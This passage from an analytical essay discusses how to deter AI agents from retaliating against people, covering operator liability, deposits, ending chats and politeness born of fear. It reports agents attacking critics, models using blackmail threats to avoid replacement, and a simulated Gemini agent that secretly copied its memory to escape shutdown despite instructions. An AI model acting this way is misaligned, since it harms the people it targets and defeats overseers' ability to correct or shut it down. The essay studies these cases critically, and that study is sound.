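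The obvious response is to punish operators, who have money, careers and legal identities, and who decide what an agent may do without asking them. Shambaugh wants laws on operator liability, a way to identify agents and trace their owners, and a duty on platforms to enforce the rules. He does not think AI companies' safeguards are enough, because people can run openly available models on their own computers.

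The deterrent effect of liability would depend heavily on how often victims can trace an agent's operator. Suppose supervising an agent properly costs its operator £500 and would prevent one attack, for which a court would award the victim £10,000. If victims can trace only 2 per cent of operators, the operator can expect to pay £200 and will save money by not supervising. If they can trace 10 per cent, the expected cost is £1,000 and supervision is cheaper. Courts could also increase the expected cost by raising the award, but this would not deter operators who are sure that nobody will find them.

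An operator can supervise an agent by insisting on approving every public post. Nick LeCompte, a reader of The Shamblog, was therefore too pessimistic when he doubted that operators could do more than edit the personality file and hope that attacks become rarer. If he is right about some agents, liability could still discourage people from running them unsupervised. It would have to cover careless operators as well as malicious ones, because Rathbun's operator denied having ordered the attack.

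Another approach would be to give the agent itself something to lose, such as a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct or a verified identity with a long record of good work. A deposit mainly deters whoever paid it. An identity that the agent tries to preserve might deter the agent, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist losing it, and the models in the blackmail test used threats to keep what they stood to lose.

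Lynch and colleagues describe a milder example in a simulation based on the Rathbun case. The operator asked the agent, a Gemini model, to close its outstanding work before a shutdown. Its instructions were to comply gracefully. The agent first copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make their own copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the public request and secretly saved another copy. This is one transcript from a search for bad behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. But a shutdown, the main penalty an operator can impose, is less of a threat to an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

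An approaching shutdown weakens deterrence, as the last round of a repeated game does. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in games with deadlines, although that comparison rests on twelve games and the scenarios also differed in other ways. The prospect of a bad reputation may not restrain an agent that its operator is about to replace.

### Deterring abuse, criticism or oversight

A believable threat may still discourage people from doing something they ought to do. Bing Chat and Rathbun targeted people over criticism or a refusal, and the models in Anthropic's test threatened people who were entitled to replace them. If this pressure had worked, companies would have found it harder to correct their systems.

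Threats are also likely to work better against critics than against criminals. A thief who tricks a shopping agent into sending him a laptop keeps the laptop, so only a substantial penalty will deter him. A critic or safety inspector usually gains little personally, because most of the benefit of their work goes to other people. Suppose a volunteer gains 1 by reporting a fault, whereas the dishonest supplier gained 10 by cheating, and the penalty is again 40. The volunteer does better to keep quiet if reporting raises the chance of retaliation by more than 2.5 percentage points. The supplier is deterred only if cheating raises it by more than 25 points.

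Employers and laws can offset the deterrent effect of a threat by protecting people who report problems. Matt O'Brien had the support of the Associated Press when Bing Chat insulted him, but Shambaugh was a volunteer maintainer. Some maintainers in his position would probably have merged a harmless change to avoid the trouble, and nobody would have heard about it.

Rules about which acts an agent may punish could help, but the agent would have to apply them correctly. A person who feeds an assistant hostile instructions may be a thief or a researcher testing its defences, and their messages can look identical. Someone who repeatedly tells an assistant that it is wrong may be harassing it or correcting a real error. If the agent itself decides whether it has been wronged, the people it punishes by mistake will tend to be those who most need to be able to challenge it. The communities Ostrom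 studied dealt with this problem by making monitors accountable to the people they monitored.

### Ending the conversation instead

An AI system can also respond to abuse by withdrawing. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat in its consumer applications. Claude was supposed to use it only as a last resort, when a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asked it to end the chat. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat if someone might be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others. The company introduced the feature mainly as a precaution, in case the model's welfare matters.

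Ending a chat withholds help because of something the user did earlier, so it counts as retaliation in the sense used here, but it is one of the mildest forms. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so someone Claude misjudges loses a few minutes. Claude needs no lasting record of the offence, and nobody outside the conversation is harmed.

Such a small penalty will not deter a determined abuser, who can start a new chat. Withdrawal works mainly by stopping the abuser from getting anything out of the current one. In the formula, it reduces the gain from the act, whereas Rathbun's attack was an attempt to increase the penalty. Reducing the gain is safer when accusations may be false, because an innocent user loses little.

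Withdrawal is more serious when people depend on the system. A user who loses one chatbot session can go elsewhere, but a customer whose bank's agent refuses to deal with her may be unable to pay her rent. The bank would need to have a person take over. It should also make sure that the agent does not hold a lasting grievance and keep refusing her over an old quarrel.

An open refusal also shows people that there is a disagreement. Anthropic wrote a constitution to guide Claude's behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues quote its instruction to prefer "raising concerns or declining to continue" to more drastic action. An engineer whose agent refuses a task can argue with it, change the instructions or do the work another way, without having to wonder whether the agent will take revenge.

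### Politeness as a precaution

Some people are already polite to AI systems in case those systems ever turn on them. In a late 2024 survey of AI users by the magazine publisher Future, 67 per cent of the Americans reported being polite to chatbots. Most of these did so because they thought it was right, but 12 per cent of all the American users gave a possible AI uprising as their reason. Some of them were presumably joking, and fearing an uprising is different from fearing that a chatbot will hold a grudge over an earlier argument. The survey also did not check whether people behaved as they reported.

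The television writer Rob Long made the same joke about memory in his Washington Examiner column *AI revenge*. He had sworn at Siri and Alexa for years, and imagined their more capable successors finding the record. He worried that AI would remember people perfectly and "without context", and said that any future politeness from him would be self-preservation. Although he was joking, he had noticed the difference between a permanent record and the way people forgive bad behaviour by forgetting it.

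Other people recommend politeness for practical reasons. In IBTimes UK's *'You Should Be Nice to AI'* (2026), the New York Times reporter Erin Griffith suggests that it may get better results from agents. According to the article, experts consider clear goals and constructive feedback more important, and there is no convincing evidence that AI systems feel distress. Someone who follows Griffith's advice wants good work from a tool and may not fear it.

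Politeness is a poor measure of whether fear makes people honest, because a polite user can still lie. A researcher could tell half the users in a group that their assistant keeps a permanent record of how people treat it, and the other half that it forgets everything. If the first half insulted it less but also stopped pointing out its mistakes, belief in the record would be suppressing criticism as well as abuse.
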